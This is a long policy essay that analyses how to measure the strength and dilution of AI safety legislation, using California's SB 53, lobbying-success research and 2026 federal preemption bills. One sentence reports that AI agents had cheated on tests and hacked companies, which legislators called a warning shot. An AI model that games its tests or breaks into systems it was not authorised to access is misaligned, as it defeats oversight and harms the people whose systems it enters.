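AI safety advocates disagree about whether large opening demands help their cause. Supporters cite anchoring and also hope to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians take seriously. Some legislators may privately favor strict rules but keep quiet until someone else proposes them. A bill that only requires safety plans may also look moderate next to a group's call to halt the largest training runs. Social movement researchers call this a radical flank effect, and their evidence on it is mixed.

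Critics answer that busy policymakers judge a proposal partly by who brings it, so an extreme demand can discredit milder ones from the same people. Their usual example is a 2023 essay in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. Critics say people in Washington still cite the essay as a reason not to listen to anyone worried about AI. They also fear a backlash in which an alarming proposal unites companies that would have ignored a smaller one.

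Many critics would rather collect small gains that are hard to reverse, so that officials gain experience and legal authority that later rules can extend. They could cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their most powerful models, as an example until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Supporters of large demands also doubt that moderation earns much goodwill. In their experience, officials complain more about visitors who don't understand how a bill becomes law than about radical ideas. Companies that oppose regulation have an incentive to call any rule extreme, and trade groups kept objecting to SB 53 after its audit requirement was removed. A modest law that needs a decade of amendments is also of little use to someone who expects dangerous AI within three years, so they may prefer a small chance of passing something much stronger.

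The two camps are often discussing different tactics, extreme demands from campaigners and padding in the bill. A campaign group can demand a halt to AI training without any legislator putting one in a bill. If the demand makes the sponsor's bill look moderate, the sponsor benefits without padding it, and little is lost between the draft and the law. If the sponsor pads the bill, the extreme demand becomes part of the text that opponents quote and legislators vote on. Evidence that outspoken campaigners help a cause therefore doesn't show that sponsors should pad their bills.

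A sponsor who pads a bill also has to deal with the same colleagues on the next one. *Winning a battle but losing the war*, a study of anchoring in price negotiations, warns that the tactic can bring short-term gains but long-term losses because it damages the user's reputation. Suppose the padded bill in the earlier example passes with probability 0.58. It yields 0.58 × 34, or about 19.7 points on average, which is 1.7 more than the sincere bill. If the sponsor's reputation for exaggerating lowers the chance of passing a second 30-point bill from 0.6 to 0.5, the sponsor loses 3 points on average on that bill, which is more than the padding gained on the first.

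Nobody has tested either side's view on AI bills. The negotiation studies favor the critics' case against extreme demands, but they don't show that sponsors should file only what they expect to pass. Modest padding could still help, and the point at which padding becomes excessive probably differs between legislatures, as it does between products on eBay.

### Concessions made before filing

Sponsors can also make concessions before anyone sees a draft. They may ask the governor's staff what would provoke a veto, or drop a clause because a committee chair has killed it before. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction. The public record begins after these concessions, so measuring from it underestimates dilution.

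Suppose a sponsor wants a law that scores 60 for strength, learns that the governor will veto anything above the low 30s, and introduces a bill that scores 32. The enacted law scores 30. It is about 6% weaker than the introduced bill, but only half as strong as the law the sponsor wanted.

This error is largest where opponents are strongest. In a state with a weak industry lobby, a sponsor might file a bill with a strength score of 60 and finish at 40, a loss of 33%. The same sponsor might file at 22 and finish at 20 in a state with a powerful lobby, a loss of 9%. Anyone who used these percentages to measure the lobby's influence would conclude that it was weaker in the second state, even though the law there is half as strong.

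When Senator Wiener first added duties to SB 53, he had already made a concession by leaving out the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed. Comparing SB 53's drafts with each other therefore can't reveal that loss. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 does, but the analyst then has to decide whether a bill the governor had already rejected is a reasonable baseline.

A single bill can contain both errors. A sponsor may leave out a shutdown requirement because they think it has no chance of passing, while asking for ten times the fine they expect to get. The omission makes the measured loss too small and the inflated fine makes it too large, but there is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

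### Looking for padding in an AI bill

No one has published a direct measurement of how much sponsors of AI safety bills ask for beyond what they expect to get, so analysts have to rely on indirect signs.

The most obvious evidence is what sponsors say. While a bill is moving, sponsors have strong reason to deny that it contains padding, because opponents would insist on removing whatever they admitted was expendable. After it passes, they can protect their reputations by saying that the lost provisions hardly mattered. Assemblymember Bores's defense of losing the RAISE Act's whistleblower section might mean that the section was always expendable, or that Bores was making the best of a defeat. A statement from before the bargaining, such as a strategy memo or an email to a supporter, would be much better evidence.

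Early concessions are another sign of padding. A sponsor who drops a demand at the first objection and asks for nothing in return may never have expected to keep it. But sponsors also drop clauses quickly when someone points out a drafting error or a cost they had missed. How long a clause survives is not a reliable guide either. SB 53's audit requirement lasted less than seven weeks, but an Assembly committee had added it, and its members may well have meant it to stay in the bill.

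An analyst can also look for provisions that nobody defended. Committee hearings and letters of support show which clauses a bill's backers argued for, and a demanding clause that none of them mentioned may be padding. But supporters may also stay silent because they think a clause is safe or don't want to draw attention to it. A skilled negotiator will also defend padding loudly, since giving up a demand that nobody seems to care about gains little in return.

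A sponsor's behavior after a defeat may be more revealing, because repeating a failed demand is risky. Wiener put SB 1047's whistleblower protection and CalCompute into the first substantive text of SB 53, so they were probably not padding in the earlier bill. Dropping a demand is weaker evidence that it was padding. Wiener did not bring back the shutdown requirement, but the veto is enough to explain that, and Newsom's later order to revive the idea shows that a rejected demand can become acceptable within two years.

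Researchers could measure padding directly by asking sponsors, before they file, to write down which provisions they expect to survive. The researchers would keep the answers sealed until the legislative session ended. The padding would be the filed draft's score minus the score of the text the sponsor expected to pass. A sponsor would have to trust the researchers completely, because opponents who saw a leaked answer would know which provisions they could remove without conceding anything in return.

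## What does comparison with the advocates' ideal show?

An introduced draft contains both provisions its sponsor wants and provisions the sponsor is ready to give up. An advocacy group has no bill to get through committee, so it can publish everything it thinks a law should require. The difference between that ideal and the final law shows how much protection the group thinks is still missing.

Political scientists who study lobbying make the same comparison and call it preference attainment. Dür (2008) explains in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that a researcher identifies each group's ideal point, the policy it would like best, and measures how far the outcome fell from it. Other methods reconstruct how a decision came about or ask people which groups are powerful. Preference attainment needs only the groups' positions and the result, so it works even when all the lobbying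 was secret, and researchers can apply it to many laws at once. Vannoni (2016) complained in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the method had come to monopolize research on influence although the literature still lacked a discussion of what it does and doesn't measure.

### Close to the law but no better off

On the invented scale used earlier, having no law scores 0 and the final law scores 30. A safety campaign wants a law that scores 100, a trade association wants one that scores 15, and a third group wants no law.

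| Group | Ideal | Distance from no law | Distance from final law | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaign | 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Trade association | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Opponents of any law | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

The trade association did best as measured by the distance between its ideal and the final law, but it gained nothing from the bill's passage. The law is 15 points too strong for the association, and having no law would have been 15 points too weak. The campaign gained the most of the three, although the law is 70 points weaker than the campaign wants.

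The last column uses the formula from Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*:

gain = |ideal − no-law outcome| − |ideal − final law|

The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. The formula assumes that a group dislikes a law that is too strong as much as one that is too weak by the same amount. The retained share instead counts extra regulation as a success, so it would give the trade association 30/15, or 200%, for a law twice as strong as it wanted. It therefore makes sense only for groups that wanted at least as much regulation as they got.

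One of the real cases Dür and colleagues studied was an EU rule on car tire noise. Tire and car manufacturers wanted no tightening of the existing limits. Without a new law, those limits would have stayed the same, so the manufacturers' position and the outcome without a law are both at 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tires, which is at 100. The final limits ranged from 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tire's width, and a European Commission official placed them at about 75. The environmental groups therefore gained 75 points and the manufacturers lost 75.

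### What 112 European disputes showed

*Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) tested several measures of lobbying success on 112 disputed issues in EU legislation. For each issue, Commission officials had placed the groups' positions, the final outcome and the reversion point (the outcome if no law passed) on a scale from 0 to 100. The results depended on whether a measure took the reversion point into account. On 18 of the issues, the final outcome was the reversion point, so no group gained anything, even if it liked the result.

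The 2015 paper draws on the same data and shows how much this choice can change the result. Business groups were typically closer to the final outcome than citizen groups, which campaign for causes such as the environment, so business did better by distance alone. But business had mostly wanted little or no new regulation, and the typical law moved policy away from that position. Measured from the reversion point, citizen groups gained 25 points on average, while business lost about 2. About 65% of citizen groups gained more than five points, compared with 39% of business groups.

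Part of that gap comes from the way the measure works. For 36% of the business actors, the reversion point was the ideal, so they could score no higher than zero, and only by preventing any change. With AI laws, likewise, a campaign that starts with almost no legal protection will look successful after nearly any law passes, while a company that wanted no law will look like it lost even if its lobbyists removed most of the bill.

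### Percentages and points can disagree

Researchers can also express a group's gain as a fraction instead of a difference. When Bernhagen and colleagues calculated their relative-improvement measure both ways, the two versions correlated at only 0.54, so each accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. Using squared instead of absolute distances mattered far less; those two versions correlated at 0.97.

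The fraction in the 2015 paper can give a different result from the difference form. It adds 100 to the group's gain and divides the result by the group's remaining distance from the outcome plus 100. Suppose a law moves policy from 0 to 50. A group that wanted 100 has gained 50 points and is still 50 points short, so its fraction is 150/150, or 1. On another issue, a company wants policy to stay at 0, and it does. The company has gained nothing and has no distance left, so its fraction is 100/100, also 1. The group and the company are equally successful by the fraction, even though they are 50 points apart on the difference form.

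The retained share divides a law's score by the score its advocates wanted. Ambitious ideals can reverse its rankings, just as padding can. A law that scores 30 when its advocates wanted 100 has lost 70% of the ideal, while one that scores 8 when its advocates wanted 10 has lost 20%, so the higher-scoring law ranks as more diluted.

This doesn't undermine the European findings. Bernhagen and colleagues report that different ways of including the reversion point led to largely similar conclusions, and in the 2015 paper business was still at a disadvantage when measured by the fraction. But those conclusions rest on averages over hundreds of positions, so a few odd scores barely affect them. A claim about dilution usually concerns a single law, so an odd score can't be averaged out. Anyone who quotes a percentage should therefore also give the gain in points, and state the ideal and the no-law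 outcome used to calculate both.

### What one group found missing from SB 53

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, called California's SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It named four things that a national law would need.

SB 53 falls short of the advocates' ideal in four ways. First, it holds companies to their published commitments, but nobody checks systematically, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Second, it lacks standards. According to the advocates, a developer could publish a plan saying that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, and could drop any commitment by publishing a new version. Third, no agency can update the law's requirements as the technology changes. Finally,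 the law provides for no emergency response, and it doesn't require a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk.

The complaint about standards describes the statute accurately. California State Assembly staff wrote in September 2025 that the bill simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But Transformer pointed out that published safety policies could help judges decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits, so a developer with an empty plan might give evidence to anyone who sued it. A scorer who read only the statute would miss this legal pressure to write a stronger plan.

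The group's complaint about updating is much weaker for California. It noted that state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can probably amend their own laws, whereas Congress may take years to change a federal law even when there is general agreement. The same text is therefore further from the group's ideal as a federal law than as a California one. Quoting "woefully inadequate" as a verdict on the California law changes the baseline.

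### Other groups, other ideals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants something far stronger because it believes catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Its researchers have drafted an international agreement that would prohibit research leading towards such systems and verify that countries comply. The conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), concedes that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. Under SB 53, developers describe their precautions and may then continue, so the law achieves very little of what MIRI wants. It would still lack most of it if all four missing elements were added.

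The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thinks SB 53 already goes too far. In its *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the network's director supported the aim of transparency but objected to states regulating AI at the model level, and asked for a single federal framework. If the network's ideal is no state law of this kind, the share of the ideal lost is undefined. If it would accept a light disclosure rule, SB 53 probably goes further than its ideal.

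Even supporters of SB 53 judged it by different ideals. In a California State Senate press release, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called it "a triumph for transparency and trust". His praise is compatible with the complaint that the bill verifies nothing, since a law can have excellent disclosure rules and still leave out everything else a group wants.

The most ambitious group can also affect the scores of all the others. In the European studies, the two groups furthest apart set the ends of each scale. Suppose a moderate safety group's ideal is at 100, no law is at 0 and the final law is at 30. If researchers then add a group that wants a ban, and judge its ideal to be three times as far from no law as the moderate ideal, the ban becomes the new 100. The moderate ideal falls to about 33 and the law to 10, so the moderate group's gain shrinks from 30 points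 to 10. The law still retains 30% of what the moderate group wanted, so percentages are the better measure in this respect.

A longer checklist can lower a law's score in a similar way. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale starting at 0. The law gets a 2, meaning partial alignment, for security, transparency and cooperation, a 1 for five other principles, and a 0 for data stewardship and explainability. If the top level is worth 3, the ratings add up to 11 out of 30, or 37%. A reader who cares only about catastrophic risk might leave out the two principles that scored 0, which raises the score to 11 out of 24, or 46%. A reader who wanted only the three best-rated principles would get 67%.

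The zero for data stewardship also shows that scoring one statute alone can mislead. Another California law, AB 2013, already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It doesn't cover all the criteria in the Stanford analysis, but Californians have more protection in this area than a zero suggests.

### Groups care about more than strength

The reaction to a federal proposal in June 2026 suggests that groups differ over more than how much a law should demand, which is the only difference a single scale captures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Licensed independent organizations would check large developers twice a year and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a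 day. For three years, the bill would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

On verification and standards, this draft comes much closer than SB 53 to what Americans for Responsible Innovation had requested seven months earlier. Yet the group's president, Carson, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the focus on catastrophic risk but said that the draft fell short and didn't justify overriding the states. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". These reactions are nearly the opposite of what one would have predicted from a strength score based on developers' duties.

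An analyst could score the duties and the preemption clause separately, but would then have to decide how much each one matters to each group. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on only 20% of issues but may still be very successful if those are the ones it cares about most. Conversely, a safety group might get most of its list and still prefer no bill, because the one clause it dislikes would stop states from acting.

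### Stated ideals can be tactical, and they change

Groups' published positions don't always match what they want. Dür warns that interviews may reveal the position a group has chosen to take rather than its actual preference, even when researchers ask after the decision. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, add that groups have an incentive to misstate their preferences if they expect to make concessions later. An advocates' ideal, like a bill, can therefore contain provisions included only to be bargained away. A group may also ask for less than it wants to seem reasonable.

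Such statements are hard to interpret. In February 2026, Senator Wiener, SB 53's author, said that the law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had said almost the opposite. But Wiener was defending the law against a presidential order that discouraged state regulation, and he also predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor. He may have been describing a standard he could accept rather than his ideal. The advocacy group was arguing against using SB 53 as the federal standard, so it had little reason to dwell on the law's strengths.

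Advocates' ideals also change as the risks become clearer. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state frontier laws responded to reports that AI agents had cheated on tests and hacked companies. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls these incidents "a warning shot to us all". Later that month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

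If such incidents persuade a group to raise its ideal from 100 to 150, a law that scores 30 goes from 70% short of the ideal to 80% short, even though nobody has amended it. An analyst judging what legislators did in 2025 should use what the group wanted in 2025. The newer ideal is more useful for deciding what to add next.

The law can also move towards the ideal. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a California law, passed around the start of September, that creates a framework for independent organizations to test frontier models before release. That law addresses part of the verification gap without amending SB 53.

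### Missing protections and removed ones

The distance between an outcome and a group's ideal doesn't show who caused it. A group may be far from the outcome and still have prevented one it would have liked even less. Dür suggests that a study of the 1992 climate convention may have underrated the United States' influence for this reason, since it used a method based on closeness, and such methods put groups with extreme preferences at a disadvantage. When Oeri and colleagues surveyed 312 organizations involved in Swiss energy policy, those with larger political budgets tended to be seen as more influential, both by themselves and by others, but to have lower preference attainment.

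An outcome close to what a group wanted doesn't prove that the group influenced it either. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, found that larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they did little lobbying. An AI company that is happy with a law may have had no influence on its wording.

An analyst has to check the drafts to find out what opponents removed. The next table shows whether earlier versions of SB 53 had the four gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified.

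| Missing from the law | In an earlier version? |
|---|---|
| Verification | Yes, as yearly audits from 2030 |
| Standards for safety plans | No |
| Updating by an agency | Partly, as a power to redefine which developers the law covers |
| Emergency response | No |

The late amendments explain why SB 53 lacks audits and a power to update the definition, but not the other two gaps. SB 53 never contained those other two provisions, so a campaigner who presented all four gaps as concessions to industry would be wrongly blaming the late amendments for two of them.

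The group's list also leaves out some real cuts. The group credits SB 53 with protecting whistleblowers but doesn't mention the late cuts to that protection or to the reporting of stolen model weights. Perhaps it thought these cuts were minor, or had no room for them in a short paper about federal law.

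## What would have happened with no law at all?

Once a bill has passed, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so an analyst has to estimate that outcome in one of two ways.

A frozen baseline assumes the situation just before the law passed would have continued unchanged. A forecast baseline estimates how things would have developed without the law, including what companies, courts and other governments would have done. Suppose developers take precautions worth 10 points on the day a governor signs a bill, and the law raises that to 30. Measured against the frozen baseline, the law adds 20 points. If competition would soon have led developers to drop half their precautions, the forecast baseline is 5 and the law adds 25. If pressure from customers would have doubled the precautions, the forecast baseline is 20 and the law adds 10.

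Government economists face the same choice when they assess regulations. In its Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to compare a proposed rule with their best assessment of the world without it. Agencies should consider how markets would develop, which other rules the government would issue and how well companies obey existing ones. An agency may assume that the future will resemble the present only if that is a reasonable forecast. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice between them significantly changes the results, the agency should consider using more than one. These instructions come from the 2003 version of the circular. The Biden administration issued a revised version in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version.

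Under its Better Regulation guidelines, the European Commission projects how a problem would develop if EU policy stayed the same while markets and technology changed. A baseline of this kind for a California AI bill would account for more capable models but not for a law that New York might pass the following year. Under the American approach, analysts would try to include that law.

The difference is large for AI because state laws have changed quickly. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor had not yet agreed to sign the RAISE Act, and Illinois had no frontier AI law. A baseline fixed on that day therefore includes no frontier AI law from either New York or Illinois.

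### Most campaigns change nothing

A forecast has to allow for the chance that another bill would have passed instead. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying the US federal government. To avoid studying only famous disputes, they drew organizations at random from lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The sample ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

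About 60% of the campaigns changed nothing. Whether a side was defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success, better than how much money it had.

These results make almost any enacted law look better. Suppose 100 campaigns each seek a law that would add 20 points of protection. If 60 change nothing and the other 40 gain the full 20 points, the average gain is 8 points. A sponsor who gives up half the bill and gains 10 points has still done better than average, though a ranking of enacted laws alone would put that law near the bottom.

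The 60% figure describes campaigns at all stages, including many that never attracted much attention, so it isn't the chance that a particular AI bill would have failed. SB 53 had already passed the Senate without opposition by May 2025, so its chances were much better than those of a typical campaign. The figure also measures only changes in government policy, while a forecast has to include changes that AI companies make to their safety practices when the law stays the same.

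### What belongs in the forecast

For a frontier AI law, the natural starting point is developers' voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before legislators filed SB 53, and 16 companies promised to produce them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But a company can weaken a voluntary framework at any time. Some companies may also have written theirs partly to discourage legislation, in which case they might have done less if no legislature had been considering a bill.

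Rules elsewhere also affect what companies do in California. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53. A developer that has assessed a model's risks for European regulators can publish much of that assessment in California with little extra effort. SB 53 therefore adds less for developers that sell in Europe than for those that don't.

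Existing liability law also provides some protection. People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, and the threat of a large judgment gives developers a reason to be careful. This protection is weakest for catastrophes, because the victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

Later bills are the hardest part to predict, because a bill's failure can delay legislation or prompt it. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, for example, left California without a frontier AI law for only about a year. Suppose SB 53 scores 30 and voluntary precautions score 10. Suppose also that if SB 53 had failed, there would have been a 40% chance of an equally strong law a year later. From then on, the expected score without SB 53 is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10, or 18 points, so SB 53's gain falls from 20 points to 12. If the later law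 would have scored 60, perhaps because an accident had alarmed legislators, the expected score without SB 53 rises to 30 and the gain disappears.

Passing a law can also lead to other laws. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, describes Illinois's SB 315 as a response to the California and New York laws. Illinois added a requirement for third-party audits, which federal legislators then expanded in their own draft. If the passage of California's SB 53 made the Illinois law more likely, SB 53 deserves part of the credit for those audits, even though it doesn't require audits itself.

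Analysts must also decide how much hindsight to allow. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an order in early June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Few people in Sacramento could have predicted that nine months earlier. An estimate of what SB 53 has achieved should account for the order, but a judgment of whether legislators acted sensibly in 2025 should use only what they could have known.

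### How much did SB 53 add?

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The leading developers were already doing some of what it requires, so some of its duties have more effect than others.

| Duty in SB 53 | Situation before the law | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Leading developers had published one voluntarily | A legal duty to follow it, with fines |
| Publish a report with each new model | Common, but companies chose the contents and timing | Required contents and a deadline |
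| Report critical safety incidents to the state | California had no such duty for AI developers | A new duty |
| Protect whistleblowers | General law protected employees who reported violations | Protection for covered employees who report certain dangers even if no law was broken |

Compliance in 2026 doesn't show how much of this the law caused. A company that published a framework in January may simply have updated the one it already had. Better evidence would be a company that had no framework until the law required one, or commitments that became more specific when SB 53 took effect. The law may also have stopped a company from weakening its framework as planned, but that would be hard to detect because the published document would stay the same.

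Comparing companies the law covers with companies it does not is also difficult, because nearly all the leading American developers do business in California. Incident reporting is probably the duty that added most in 2026, and the reports would be the best evidence that the law produced something new. But they are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymized summaries until January 2027, so the public knows less about this duty than about the others.

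For the leading developers, the publication rules probably changed the legal status of their promises more than their daily practice. The rules may have had more effect on companies that had promised little. Crediting SB 53 with every safety framework now online assumes a baseline of zero, which ignores years of voluntary practice.

### Laws that are worth less than none

In each example so far, the no-law outcome has scored lowest. But a law can score even lower if it prevents protection that would otherwise exist. Federal AI bills can do this through preemption, which overrides state laws.

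Suppose existing state laws provide 30 points of protection. A federal bill introduced at 45 points would preempt them, for a gain of 15. Congress then cuts the bill's duties to 20 points but keeps the preemption clause. The country is 10 points worse off than if the bill had failed. By the dilution formula, the share lost is (45 − 20) / (45 − 30), or 167%, and the retained share is −67%. A loss of more than 100% means the final law is worse than no federal law.

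The next table shows what happens if states would have kept strengthening their laws, while the federal law stayed at 45 points.

| Year | States without the federal law | With the federal law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| 5 | 70 | 45 | −25 |

The differences add up to +15 over three years but −25 over five. With a frozen baseline, the gain would be 15 in every year. In this example, a preemption clause is worth accepting if it expires after three years but not if it lasts five. If states had been likely to repeal their laws, or to pass nothing more, the longer clause would do no harm.

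The percentage formula can also fail here, because it only works if the baseline text is stronger than the no-law outcome. For the bill that Congress cut to 20 points, using the states' third-year score of 50 as the no-law outcome, the formula gives (45 − 20) / (45 − 50), or −500%. That looks like an enormous gain, although the law is 30 points worse than having none. When the baseline text is not stronger, it is safer to report the difference in points.

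### Three federal texts

Three federal proposals from 2026 show what Congress might offer in exchange for overriding state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as SB 53 requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the organizations that check developers and their frameworks. The draft would also protect contractors who report violations of federal AI law, whereas SB 53 lost its protection for contractors before it passed.

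During the three-year override of their laws on AI model development, states would keep their general laws and their laws on how people use AI, and injured people could still sue under common law. A document from Trahan's office, which Roll Call described, said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, which covers watermarks. The document also said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft doesn't distinguish that from preemption.

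The summary of the draft contains no duty equivalent to AB 2013. The closest provision is a pilot program to create a template for documenting models and their data. Californians could therefore end up with weaker protections on training data than they have now, even if the draft gave them more protection against catastrophes. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. His objection depends on a forecast of laws that states have yet to pass.

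Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It turned one part of their June draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of developers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents and publish information about each new model.
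- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether they control catastrophic risk adequately.

The bill offers something on each of the four points that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53. It provides for audits and verifiers, and a new Commerce official would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and update the rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

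The FRONTIER Act would also restore some of what SB 53 lost. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would give them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Its preemption clause covers state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The clause is narrower than the June one, but the summary includes no expiry date. States could still pass laws to protect children and regulate how people use AI.

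Even this bill could reduce protection in some ways. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would count as a large developer in California but not under the FRONTIER Act, so it would no longer have to publish a safety framework. The new Commerce official could exempt more companies by raising the coverage thresholds through regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Without that immunity, victims could try to sue a careless verifier.

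The third proposal came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June, it urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). That is a no-law test, since it depends on whether the federal law would be better than what it replaces. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

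*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, last edited on September 29, that leaves some penalties and time limits blank. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days.

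The draft would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluations, but would let them keep their laws on privacy, children and consumer protection. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

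| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered evaluators, without licenses |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No emergency power in the summary | Order from the Commerce Secretary | Court order at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI model development | Frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting | Safety disclosure, evaluations and incident reporting |
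| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry in the summary | No expiry reported |

### Would the Anthropic draft make a model harder to block?

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a suspension might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

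Courts already weigh hardship to both sides when deciding whether to issue an emergency order, so considering the developer's losses is not unusual. The critics' stronger objection is that the draft would take away other powers to suspend a model. Hashim reported that state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend one because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc reported that no federal agency or official could do so except through the Commerce Department's petition. If the department declined to act, nobody else could. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely" makes a blocking order harder to get than it is under existing law.

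Whether Calvin is right depends on how likely the existing routes are to stop a dangerous model. Suppose three authorities could each try to stop one today, each with a 20% chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A new federal procedure with a 40% chance of success would then be better than any single existing route but worse than all three together. If the three would instead succeed or fail together because they would rely on the same evidence, their combined chance is only 20%, and the new procedure is an improvement. The critics assume that the existing routes, although uncertain, together have a substantial chance of success.

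The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Secretary could issue an order directly, and the developer would have to obey the order unless a court suspended it or set it aside. Under the Anthropic draft, the department would need a court's approval first.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but also wants to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He said the standard of proof should not be so high that the government never uses that power. He added that the draft doesn't replace the government's other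 national security powers or export controls, which would leave the government more of its existing ways to act than the critics suggested.

Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. He noted that even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He also argued that the government can already stop models in practice, citing its treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5. He called the method terrible and said it had damaged relations with allies. If he is right, the no-law outcome includes an informal power that isn't written in any statute.

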